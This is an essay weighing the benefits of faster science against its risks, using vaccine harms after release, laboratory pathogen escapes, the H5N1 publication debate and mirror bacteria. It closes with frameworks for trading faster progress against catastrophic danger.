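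The mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men after the second dose. Israel, which began vaccinating in December 2020, was investigating cases by April 2021, and the FDA added a warning in June. Detection took longer partly because most countries vaccinated older people first. Among American boys aged 16 and 17, doctors reported about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine. Most patients recovered quickly. Health authorities then recommended a longer gap between doses, and Sweden, Denmark and Finland stopped giving young men the Moderna vaccine, which carried a higher risk.

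These harms were small compared with the benefits. People received about 13.7 billion doses, based on figures from Ioannidis and colleagues. If every dose had been as likely to cause a fatal clot as a first dose of AstraZeneca's vaccine, clots would have killed about 37,000 people, under 3% of the lowest estimate of lives saved. Most doses were much safer than that.

The benefits and risks of speed were much more closely balanced for young people. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that people under 20 account for 0.01% of the lives saved, or about 250 worldwide. Vaccination could still spare them serious illness, but waiting a few months to learn more about myocarditis would have done a healthy teenage boy little harm.

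Speed also made some people less willing to be vaccinated. The anthropologist Heidi Larson, who founded a project that tracks confidence in vaccines, told the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine that many people worried that developers had made the vaccines too fast and tested them too briefly. She thinks governments and scientists could have eased this fear by explaining, before vaccination began, the years of earlier research behind the vaccines.

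## What happened when vaccines caused harm after release?

Six vaccines outside the COVID-19 pandemic are well documented to have caused harm after release. Haste clearly caused the harm from one of them, the Cutter polio vaccine of 1955. In the other cases, the mistake was mostly using a vaccine too widely or leaving open a question that trials could have answered. Two of the harms were too rare for any feasible trial to find.

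| Vaccine | People vaccinated | Extra risk | Time to signal | Signal to action | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 | About 400,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 2 weeks | 2 days | 260 polio cases, 10 deaths |
| US swine flu vaccine, 1976 | 45 million | 1 in 100,000 | About 7 weeks | Under 4 weeks | About 450 cases of nerve damage |
| RotaShield, 1998–1999 | At least 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 11 months from approval | Pause within days, withdrawal after 3 months | At least 50 to 100 bowel obstructions |
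| Pandemrix, 2009 | Over 30 million in Europe | 1 in 18,400 doses for the young | 10 months | Days in Finland, 11 months for EU limits | Roughly 200 to 1,600 cases of narcolepsy |
| Dengvaxia in the Philippines, 2016–2017 | 830,000 | About 1 in 200 over five years, for children who had never had dengue | 19 months | 2 days | About 600 extra hospital admissions |
| Ixchiq, 2023–2025 | About 51,000 | 1 in 738 from age 65, 1 in 4,708 below | 17 months from approval | 3 weeks for older people, 4 months for US suspension | 32 serious cases, 3 deaths, not all due to the vaccine |

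The tolls for swine flu, RotaShield, Pandemrix and Dengvaxia are rough, because they come from multiplying the number vaccinated by the extra risk.

### The Cutter polio vaccine

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that the vaccine had worked in a large trial, and the US government licensed six manufacturers the same day. Officials had been checking samples and paperwork since January so that children could be vaccinated by summer.

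The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) describes gaps in the government's safety checks. Government scientists released most batches after reading the manufacturers' records, and completed their most sensitive test for live virus on only about half. For the trial a year earlier, three laboratories had tested every batch, and four early batches had failed because they still contained live virus. The manufacturers' records also omitted any batch that had been thrown away, so officials could not see how often the process for killing the virus failed.

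The trial used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, and none from Cutter Laboratories in California, so a bigger trial would not have helped.

On 25 April officials heard of a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. Five more reports came from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall the vaccine, and the company alerted all its distributors within an hour. *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis* (Nathanson and Hall, 1955) linked 168 cases to particular production batches. Two of the eight batches shipped accounted for 138 of those cases.

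Most of the victims had not received the vaccine themselves. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, an article from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives a later count of 94 vaccinated people, 126 of their relatives and 40 other people in their communities. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that 164 people were severely paralysed and 10 died. This is the only one of the six cases in which the harm spread from person to person. Relatives were still falling ill in June, more than a month after the recall.

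A short delay would probably have prevented the disaster. The government suspended all polio vaccination on 7 May and had agreed on stricter tests by 26 May. Scientists learned some of what those tests required from the disaster, but they could have kept the trial's triple testing without that knowledge. The Public Health Service estimated that the 4.8 million children vaccinated in school clinics would normally have had 36 polio cases in about a month. Even if the vaccine had prevented all 36, waiting a month would have done much less harm than Cutter's vaccine did. TIME's *Medicine* reported that the official inquiry blamed the government's inadequate safety tests as well as the vaccine.

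### Dengvaxia

A first dengue infection is usually mild, but a second can be much worse. In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine Dengvaxia can act as a silent first infection, which makes the child's first real infection more dangerous.

The Philippines approved Dengvaxia in December 2015 and began vaccinating schoolchildren four months later. The manufacturer, Sanofi, had run large trials over several years. In those trials, vaccinated children aged two to five were 7.45 times as likely as unvaccinated children to be hospitalized with dengue, according to *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries* (2016). Regulators therefore limited the vaccine to children aged nine and over, most of whom, in countries where dengue was common, had already had the disease. According to the same paper, the danger might apply to people of any age who had never had dengue.

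Sanofi could not easily check this, because most children in its trials had not given a blood sample before vaccination. It eventually developed a test that worked on samples taken afterwards and confirmed the danger in November 2017. The Philippines suspended the programme two days later.

*Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* assumes that 15% of the 830,000 vaccinated Filipino children, or about 125,000, had never had dengue. In the trials, vaccination raised such children's risk of hospitalisation with dengue by 44% over five years, and their risk of severe dengue by 132%. US vaccine advisers, in *Dengue Vaccine*, round the five-year risk of hospitalisation to 2% with the vaccine and 1% without it, but a 44% increase implies a gap closer to half a percentage point, or about 600 extra hospitalisations among the 125,000 children.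 The advisers also note that the difference in risk was not statistically significant, probably because the trials included few children who had never had dengue.

Among children who had already had dengue, the vaccine reduced hospitalisations by 80%. By the Philippine estimate, it prevented about 18 hospitalisations for each one it caused. The programme therefore probably did more good than harm, but testing children's blood for past dengue before vaccinating them would have avoided most of the harm while keeping most of the benefit.

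Haste contributed because the government vaccinated hundreds of thousands of children before the question about previous infection was settled. But Sanofi could have investigated that question without delaying the vaccine if it had taken blood from every participant at the start of the trials. The trials began in 2011 and the extra risk peaked in the third year after vaccination, so the danger might have been visible before any country approved the vaccine.

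### Ixchiq

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain, which can last for years. Ixchiq is a vaccine against it made from a weakened live virus. The FDA granted Ixchiq accelerated approval in November 2023 because it produced antibodies, without evidence that it prevented illness. A trial to test whether it did would have been hard to run because outbreaks start and end unpredictably. The main trial had more than 4,000 participants, according to Big Molecule Watch's *UK's MHRA Grants Marketing Authorization for Chikungunya Vaccine* (2025).

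In April 2025 the CDC presented six serious US reports of illness after vaccination. Older people had also fallen ill on the French island of Réunion, which was using the vaccine against a large outbreak. In May European and US regulators recommended no longer giving it to older people. European regulators lifted their age restriction in July, but the FDA suspended the US licence in August.

Prasad, as head of the FDA's vaccine centre, explained the decision to suspend the licence in *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*. By mid-August, 32 serious cases had been reported, including 21 hospitalisations and three deaths. Most of the cases resembled chikungunya itself. Doctors found the vaccine virus in the blood and spinal fluid of one of the people who died, an 84-year-old man.

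A feasible trial could have detected the danger to older people. At one serious case per 738 doses, a trial that vaccinated 5,000 people aged 65 and over would have had about seven serious cases. Accelerated approval allowed a smaller trial, which made it more likely that the danger would be missed.

It is less clear that suspension was right for everyone. For people spending six months in an outbreak like Réunion's, the FDA estimated how many hospitalisations the vaccine would prevent and how many serious reactions it would cause:

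| Age | Hospitalisations prevented per 100,000 doses | Serious reactions assumed by the FDA | Serious reactions actually reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–64 | 41 | 485 | 21 (all under 65) |
| 65 and over | 220 | 250 | 136 |

In both groups, the vaccine does more harm than good under the FDA's assumptions but more good than harm at the reported rates. Doctors report only some reactions, and the estimate of benefit assumes the vaccine is 97% effective, which nobody has shown. The case for suspension was therefore reasonable, but it depended heavily on how many reactions had gone unreported.

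The manufacturer, Valneva, withdrew its US licence application in January 2026 (Valneva, 2026). Regulators elsewhere have reached different conclusions. Britain limited the vaccine to healthier adults under 60 in February and withdrew its authorisation in October. British travellers can still get a vaccine that contains no live virus, according to JCVI's *Chikungunya vaccine in UK travellers* (2026). The EU still allows Ixchiq, but HPRA's *IXCHIQ (Chikungunya vaccine (live))* (2026), a notice from the Irish regulator, restricts it to people at high risk of infection. Canada and Brazil also still authorise it. Valneva reported in October that more than 61,000 Brazilians aged 18 to 59 had received it in a pilot programme, with no new safety problems. The company stands to gain from that result, but the vaccine can be a good choice for younger people who live where the disease is common even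 if it is a poor one for older tourists.

### Harms too rare for a trial

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, a US army base, and killed one of them. Scientists feared a pandemic like the one in 1918, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began in October, although the virus had not spread beyond the base.

In November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the extra risk as about ten cases per million vaccinations, or about 450 cases among 45 million people. According to the same paper, 3–10% of patients with the syndrome die and 20% still cannot walk after six months. The programme may therefore have killed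 14 to 45 people and left about 90 unable to walk for at least six months.

Longer testing would not have found this harm. A trial that vaccinated 100,000 people would have produced about one extra case, and doctors would have had no reason to blame the vaccine for it.

David Sencer, who ran the CDC in 1976, and Donald Millar, who directed the vaccination programme, defend it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They argue that if the virus had spread, the protection would have far outweighed the small risk. That justifies making the vaccine, but not necessarily giving it to tens of millions of people after months without an outbreak. The government could have stored the doses and waited, as the polio vaccine pioneer Albert Sabin recommended. Waiting would also have been risky, because vaccinating 40 million people took more than two months and flu can spread faster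 than that.

The 2009 pandemic was milder than many scientists had feared. European regulators had already approved a version of Pandemrix against bird flu, so they could authorise the pandemic version quickly with limited new testing. The vaccine contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

Some children who received the AS03-adjuvanted H1N1 vaccine developed narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. In Finland, where 75% of children got the vaccine, *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence* found 9.0 cases per 100,000 vaccinated children a year, compared with 0.7 among the unvaccinated. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* reports no sign of the problem with pandemic vaccines that used a different adjuvant, MF59.

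*Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* pools studies from several countries and estimates one extra case per 18,400 doses in children and adolescents. A trial that vaccinated 30,000 children would have produced one or two cases. Doctors might not have diagnosed them until long afterwards, because the first sign is sleepiness. The risk for adults was much lower, at 0.6 cases per 100,000 doses in England.

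A Finnish doctor suspected a link between the Pandemrix vaccine and narcolepsy in December 2009, and neurologists discussed it in February, according to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*. The suspicion became public in August 2010, long after Europe's vaccination campaigns had ended. Sharing it sooner could still have prevented some cases. *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* reports that Britain used Pandemrix again the following winter because it was short of seasonal flu vaccine.

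Haste increased the harm from both flu vaccines because so many people received them at once, not because a longer trial would have found the problem. Vaccinating fewer people at first would have limited the harm, but in 2009 it would also have left people unprotected during a pandemic.

### What RotaShield's withdrawal cost

In August 1998, the US approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Nobody had rushed the vaccine, but it sometimes caused intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides inside another part, blocking the bowel.

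CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines found five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 given a placebo, a faint hint of risk that could easily have been due to chance. By July 1999 there were 15 reports from general use. The CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after vaccination, and only 11 of the reported cases were known to fall in that week. But doctors report only a fraction of cases, so the agency recommended pausing use of the vaccine while it investigated. It later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

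The decision made sense in the US, where rotavirus killed only 20 to 60 children a year. Vaccinating all four million babies born each year would have caused 400 to 800 cases of intussusception, most of them treatable. In poor countries rotavirus was far deadlier. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (Patel, Clark and colleagues, 2012) cites a World Health Organization estimate of 453,000 deaths worldwide in 2008. But the US decision led to RotaShield's withdrawal everywhere, as *A benefit–risk analysis of rotavirus vaccination, France, 2015* notes.

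Intussusception is also more dangerous where hospitals are scarce. *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age* reports that it kills up to a quarter of patients in developing countries. Even so, RotaShield would very probably have saved many more children there than it killed. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* models later rotavirus vaccines in 135 low- and middle-income countries and estimates that they would prevent 74,000 deaths and cause 201, or about 370 prevented for each one caused. RotaShield's risk was roughly five to nine times as high, so if it had worked as well as the later vaccines, it would have prevented about 40 to 80 deaths for each one it caused.

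*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* argues that the failure to test and use RotaShield in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths in a decade. That estimate is probably too high, because countries would have needed years to introduce the vaccine. The World Health Organization recommended the later rotavirus vaccines worldwide in 2009, but by May 2016 only 38 of the low-income countries eligible for international vaccine funding had introduced them, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. If RotaShield had reached an average of 20% of the children at risk over ten years and prevented half the deaths among them, it would have saved about 450,000 lives at the 2008 death rate. This scenario is invented, but even a tenth of that benefit would far exceed the known deaths from all six vaccines.

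A larger trial could have discovered RotaShield's risk before approval. Companies tested each of the later vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq, in more than 60,000 infants. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* explains that these trials were still too small to detect a risk below one in 10,000, and general use later revealed one to six extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants. This time health authorities kept recommending the vaccines because the benefits were much greater. But the first international recommendation did not come until 2006, seven years after RotaShield's withdrawal, and children in the poorest countries waited even longer.

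### Lost trust

A vaccine scare can also do harm by putting people off other vaccines. The best evidence comes from the Philippines, where Heidi Larson's Vaccine Confidence Project surveyed people before and after the Dengvaxia scandal. Between 2015 and 2018, the share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82% to 21%.

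These are enormous drops for a programme that probably prevented many more hospitalisations than it caused. Parents had consented without knowing that the vaccine could make dengue worse, and many blamed it for deaths that had other causes. The Philippines then had a large measles outbreak in 2019. The Dengvaxia scandal was probably not the only reason, because measles vaccination had already been falling for years.

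The evidence on the 1976 swine flu vaccine is much weaker. The programme damaged the government's reputation, but it would have been embarrassing even without the nerve damage, because the pandemic never came. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* reports that authorities set up new systems to watch for side effects of the 2009 vaccine because of public interest in its safety. That vaccine was also based on a virus partly from pigs. This suggests people remembered 1976, but it does not show how many refused a vaccine because of what happened then.

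Sources disagree about how the Cutter disaster affected public trust. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* argues that it laid the groundwork for distrust of drug companies. The CDC's article credits the agency's own investigators with restoring confidence. They published daily reports, traced the cases to one company and allowed vaccination with other companies' products to resume from 13 May, less than a week after the national suspension. Neither source measures trust before and after the disaster. Openness may have helped in 1955, but restoring trust was harder in the Philippines because parents there could not easily find out whether their child was among the 15% at greater risk.

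## When can a mistake be corrected after release?

Regulators have often been slow to notice that a drug or vaccine was harmful, but once they acted, the number of new victims usually fell quickly. They could limit the damage because most medical harms meet five conditions:

- The harm falls on separate patients, so one injury does not lead to another.
- It appears soon enough for doctors to connect it with the product.
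- Researchers can count the cases and compare them with the number they would expect by chance.
- It stops when people stop using the product.
- It is small compared with the benefits of the products that work.

The imaginary cancer drug would destroy the livers of about 100 in every million patients. If regulators withdraw it after ten cases, when roughly 100,000 people have taken it, they spare the other 90, but not the ten whose injuries revealed the danger.

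A product that fails even one condition can do much more damage. Vioxx, a painkiller, caused heart attacks, which are so common that doctors had little reason to blame the drug for any particular one. It may have killed tens of thousands of Americans. Most of the people harmed by Cutter's polio vaccine had not received it. High-hazard research can fail all five conditions.

### What a clean record is worth

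If none of n patients has a side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. If each patient has probability p of having the side effect, the chance that all n escape it is (1 − p)^n. This is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and it falls to 5% when np is 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with an operation. The rule works for groups of more than 30.

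If a drug trial of 3,000 people finds no cases of a particular harm, the rate of that harm is probably below one in 1,000. A drug with a rate just under that limit could still harm almost 1,000 of its first million users. Researchers would need a trial of about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 100,000.

To correct a mistake after release, people must also recognise a case of harm when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a trial reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long.

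The rule applies to years as well as patients. If research has caused no catastrophe in 50 years, the yearly chance of one is probably below 3/50, or 6%. The risk could still be serious. At 1% a year, as in Jones's example, there would be about a three in five chance of going 50 years without a catastrophe. The record also covers older technology, which may have been safer. And if the catastrophe were the end of humanity, any society able to check its record would find no catastrophe, even if it had survived only by luck.

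Drug trials are small, so monitoring continues after approval, and the first million users serve as a larger trial. This can't protect anyone if a single failure causes a pandemic, because the first sign of the problem is the pandemic itself.

### Viruses that escaped

Germs have accidentally escaped from laboratories in 70 reported incidents since 1901, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Of these, 56 caused cases in the wider community and 29 caused deaths.

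The most widespread case was probably the flu of 1977. That May, an H1N1 flu virus appeared at almost the same time in three parts of northeast China. H1N1 had disappeared from humans 20 years earlier, so young people had no immunity to it. The virus spread through the Soviet Union and then around the world. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 3,280 cadets (76%) fell ill within nine days.

Flu viruses change constantly, but the 1977 H1N1 virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had very probably spent the intervening years in a freezer. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, consider a laboratory accident, a biological weapon and a vaccine trial that went wrong, and find vaccine research the most plausible source. Soviet scientists had tested live flu vaccines on almost 40,000 children between 1962 and 1973,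 and many samples of the 1977 virus had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains. A leading Chinese virologist also told a colleague that the virus came from vaccine trials that deliberately exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

The 1976 swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix revived interest in H1N1 vaccines. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization meeting that April urged extreme caution with live vaccines based on the Fort Dix strain because the vaccine virus might spread. If Rozo and Gronvall are right, research meant to protect people from pandemic flu caused the 1977 pandemic, which involved an older strain.

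The virus happened to be mild, killing fewer than five people in every 100,000, less than ordinary seasonal flu. But nobody could withdraw it, and its descendants kept causing seasonal flu until another H1N1 virus displaced them in 2009. Nobody could learn much from the mistake either. The World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory accident after Soviet and Chinese laboratories told it they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that the suspicion about vaccine trials emerged only decades later, and adds that a laboratory may not know about its own leak.

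Rozo and Gronvall warn against using the 1977 case to judge modern laboratories, because researchers then worked without today's safety rules and equipment. That is a reasonable objection to using the case to estimate current risk, but the virus was still hard to recall once released, whether it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

### Outbreaks that people stopped

In spring 2004 a student caught SARS at a virology institute in Beijing, although she did not work with the virus. She travelled home by train while ill. Her mother caught SARS and died, and a nurse who caught it from the student infected five other people. The authorities quarantined at least 747 people, and the outbreak ended. There were 11 known cases, including three other researchers who caught the virus separately at the institute.

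Quarantine worked against SARS partly because infected people rarely spread it without showing symptoms. The virus that causes COVID-19 is closely related, but people who feel well can pass it on, and quarantine failed to contain it. Whether people can stop an escaped virus depends a lot on the virus.

The virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle, sheep and pigs escaped in July 2007 from a site at Pirbright, in southern England, that a government-funded institute shared with the vaccine company Merial. The official review, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), describes a fast response. Officials banned livestock movements across Great Britain on 3 August, the same evening that tests confirmed the disease. Within a day, scientists had matched the virus to a strain known to exist in the UK only at Pirbright. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from the site's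 drains into the soil, and that vehicles had carried it towards a farm.

The government declared the outbreak over on 8 September but confirmed another case four days later. Genetic tests showed that the virus must have passed through a farm nobody had yet identified, which turned out to be 16 kilometres from the earlier cases. The disease eventually reached eight farms, and officials slaughtered 2,160 animals. The last European export restrictions ended on 31 December.

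Officials corrected this mistake even though the virus was very contagious. But they used measures that no government could use on people, such as killing every animal on an infected farm.

### Outbreaks that nobody can explain

Regulators can investigate a suspect drug because they know who made it and roughly who took it. Laboratory leaks are harder to investigate, partly because the people responsible may control the evidence. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk after workers removed a clogged filter and did not replace it. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The official toll was 66 deaths, but witnesses claimed about 105. A Russian president admitted the accident 13 years later.

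The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. The World Health Organization's scientific advisers consider spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but they cannot exclude a laboratory accident because they have not received all the information they requested. People can't tell which research to stop if they don't know whether research caused an outbreak.

### Why nobody can recall a publication

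In 2005 laboratories in 18 countries received samples of H2N2 flu by mistake. People born since 1968 had never encountered this virus, so an escape could have been serious. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, which was possible because each sample was in a particular place. Laboratories can still lose track of physical samples, though. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that in 2014 US government laboratories reported finding vials of smallpox virus that they should have destroyed or handed over 35 years earlier.

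A published method is much harder to remove. Anyone can copy it, and destroying one copy leaves the others. A journal can retract a paper, but people who have read it will still know what was in it, and the retraction may attract new readers. Rivals or terrorists can learn that something is possible even from a paper that leaves out the method. An editor can withhold a detail this year and still publish it next year, but can't take it back once it is published.

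This was the problem with two bird flu studies in 2011. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between humans. To find out whether it could start a human pandemic, teams led by the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people.

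A US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the results without the details that could help someone misuse them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full and 12–6 to publish the other.

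According to *One Study, Two Paths*, the board had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical reason, which was that the board "couldn't make redaction work". Scientists watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses might need the missing details, and no agency was willing to decide who should receive them. Secrecy was already difficult because Fouchier had presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes. The best time to decide whether the world should have this knowledge was before the experiments began.

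Publication had a plausible benefit, because a similar virus might evolve naturally. But five years later, Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits had yet to appear. No known outbreak has resulted from the papers either. But on its own, 14 years without misuse shows only that the yearly chance is probably below 19%, and the papers will remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

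### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life uses left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars. Mirror bacteria would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made any, and evolution could not produce them because it would have to reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

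In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. Animals and plants could be as vulnerable as people, and the viruses and other predators that normally limit bacterial populations might not attack mirror bacteria. The scientists urged that nobody create such organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not pose extraordinary dangers.

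WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why a release of mirror life would be difficult to correct. Most existing antibiotics would not work. Scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but they would have to make and distribute them during the emergency. Protecting every other vulnerable species would probably be impossible.

In an article by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), a scientist named Perrin objected that the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond, how bacteria cause disease and how many drugs are available. A bacterium has to do more than avoid the immune system to make someone ill, and the molecules that natural bacteria use to invade the body might not work in mirrored form.

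Scientists can investigate some of this by studying individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Some of these molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. BBC Science Focus reports that mirror proteins seem less likely to provoke an immune response, which gives the warning some support. But a living bacterium contains thousands of kinds of molecules, so experiments on a few of them can't settle how dangerous it would be. Drug developers face similar uncertainty, but they can start by giving a small dose to 20 volunteers and stop if something goes wrong, while there may be no equally safe first test of an organism that reproduces.

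For this reason, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists. They expect few reliable warning signs and recommend treating medical defences only as a limited backup. The World Health Organization thinks mirror life is probably at least a decade away, but the UN's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make it is growing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria.

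Some scientists are also working on ways to detect mirror life, and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that this may now be possible. Detection would be useful, but people would still need a way to remove the organisms.

Waiting would sacrifice little in this case. The main practical use suggested for mirror bacteria is making mirror molecules for medicine, and the World Health Organization expects that chemists could make enough of these molecules without creating a living organism.

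### When a few failures decide the total

In medicine, a few large successes can outweigh many failures, so a regulator who approves ten promising drugs can be wrong about several and still help patients overall. Three cancer approvals provided about two-thirds of the life-years that Medicare patients gained from early access, while most of the disappointing drugs failed to lengthen lives rather than shortening them.

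By contrast, high-hazard research can look safe even when its expected harm exceeds its benefit. Imagine 100 research projects that each save 1,000 lives but have a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. Together they would save 100,000 lives and cause an expected one million deaths. Yet there is a 90% chance that none of them causes a pandemic, in which case anyone who examined the results would see 100,000 lives saved and no deaths.

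These numbers are invented, and dangerous research can also have enormous successes. A flu experiment that led to a vaccine against every strain could save millions of people. But the numbers illustrate why a long list of successes is weak evidence that such research is worth the risk: the rare failure that matters most is probably missing from it.

### Learning from near misses

Most catastrophes require several things to go wrong, so researchers can learn how likely one is before it happens by studying the earlier steps. Suppose a pathogen escapes from a laboratory once every 500 years on average, and one escape in 50 starts a pandemic. One laboratory would then cause a pandemic every 25,000 years, and 100 laboratories would cause one every 250 years. If better equipment halved the number of escapes, the laboratories could confirm the improvement by counting escapes, long before they could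 detect a drop in pandemics.

The numbers in this example are invented because the real ones are uncertain. Many leaks go unreported, and the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. If none of the 70 known incidents killed millions of people, that chance is probably below about 4%, by the rule of three. But those incidents include germs that barely spread between people, so the risk from a new flu virus could be much higher.

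Near misses have led to real improvements without a deadly pandemic happening first. Before Merial could restart vaccine production at Pirbright, the UK government insisted on better drains. On 19 November 2007, less than two weeks after production resumed, a faulty valve again released live virus into the drains, which this time contained it. In 2014, after US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and related threats more dangerous.

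Pirbright also shows how easily people can ignore a warning. Before the first outbreak, the official who regulated the site knew that live virus was probably entering the drains, but he trusted a later chemical treatment to kill it. After the outbreak, the new pipes worked better than the new rules. Merial's licence required the two organisations to agree on how to share information, yet the institute did not know that Merial had resumed production.

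Near misses are least useful for dangers that have no harmless early stage. A laboratory that leaks an ordinary germ may learn to improve its filters before it handles a more dangerous one. But when someone secretly tries to misuse a published method, nobody else has a chance to learn from the attempt.

### Catastrophes that build slowly

Some dangers grow slowly enough for people to stop them after release. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later agreed to phase the gases out, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. This worked because factories could stop making CFCs and the gases already in the air could not reproduce.

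An infection leaves much less time. If cases double every four days, ten cases become about 10,000 in 40 days. If they double every month, the same growth takes ten months, which might be long enough to develop a test and trace contacts. Better surveillance can therefore make more outbreaks correctable. It helps most when there is already a way to stop the spread, as the Beijing authorities had with quarantine.

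### Delay is irreversible too

Waiting for better evidence can't be fully corrected later either, because people die in the meantime. Many more of the Californian AIDS patients would have died if the new drugs had come a year later. Children in poor countries died of rotavirus while those countries waited for a replacement for RotaShield. It would be a mistake to treat delay as safe just because its victims are harder to identify.

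People can usually end a delay when they learn that it was wrong. If a regulator holds back a good drug for a year and then approves it, patients stop dying for lack of it, much as withdrawing a bad drug stops it from harming more patients. Nobody has the same control over a virus that is spreading around the world or a method that thousands of people have downloaded. When the evidence is poor and a wrong delay would do about as much damage as a wrong release, it makes sense to prefer the mistake that people can stop.

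This argument for waiting is weaker when the delayed research could itself prevent a catastrophe. Scientists could make COVID-19 vaccines quickly only because others had spent years studying mRNA and related coronaviruses. If governments had stopped that work in 2015 for fear of an accident, lifting the ban in 2020 would not have recovered the missing years before millions of people died. Stopping work on mirror bacteria looks like an easy choice because they have few expected benefits and will not arise naturally. The choice is much harder for risky flu research, because the next pandemic may come from wild birds whether or not anyone does the experiments.

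## How much added danger would outweigh the gains of faster science?

People accept some danger in exchange for faster progress, but it is hard to say how much. Doing so requires measuring the lives that speed saves and the lives it endangers in the same units. Matt Clancy has tried to do this for science as a whole, and Nick Bostrom for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The economist Li Gan has worked out when slowing AI down would make it safer.

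### A year of science against a year of engineered pandemics

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) imagines pausing science for one year. People would eventually be slightly poorer and die slightly younger. But the "time of perils", when small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature, would begin a year later. That delay is valuable because something else, such as advanced AI, might transform the world before the danger arrives.

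Clancy explains the trade-off using the example of a family. Suppose the time of perils begins when a child is born and raises everyone's yearly chance of dying by d. An extra year of science exposes the child to one more year of this danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes.

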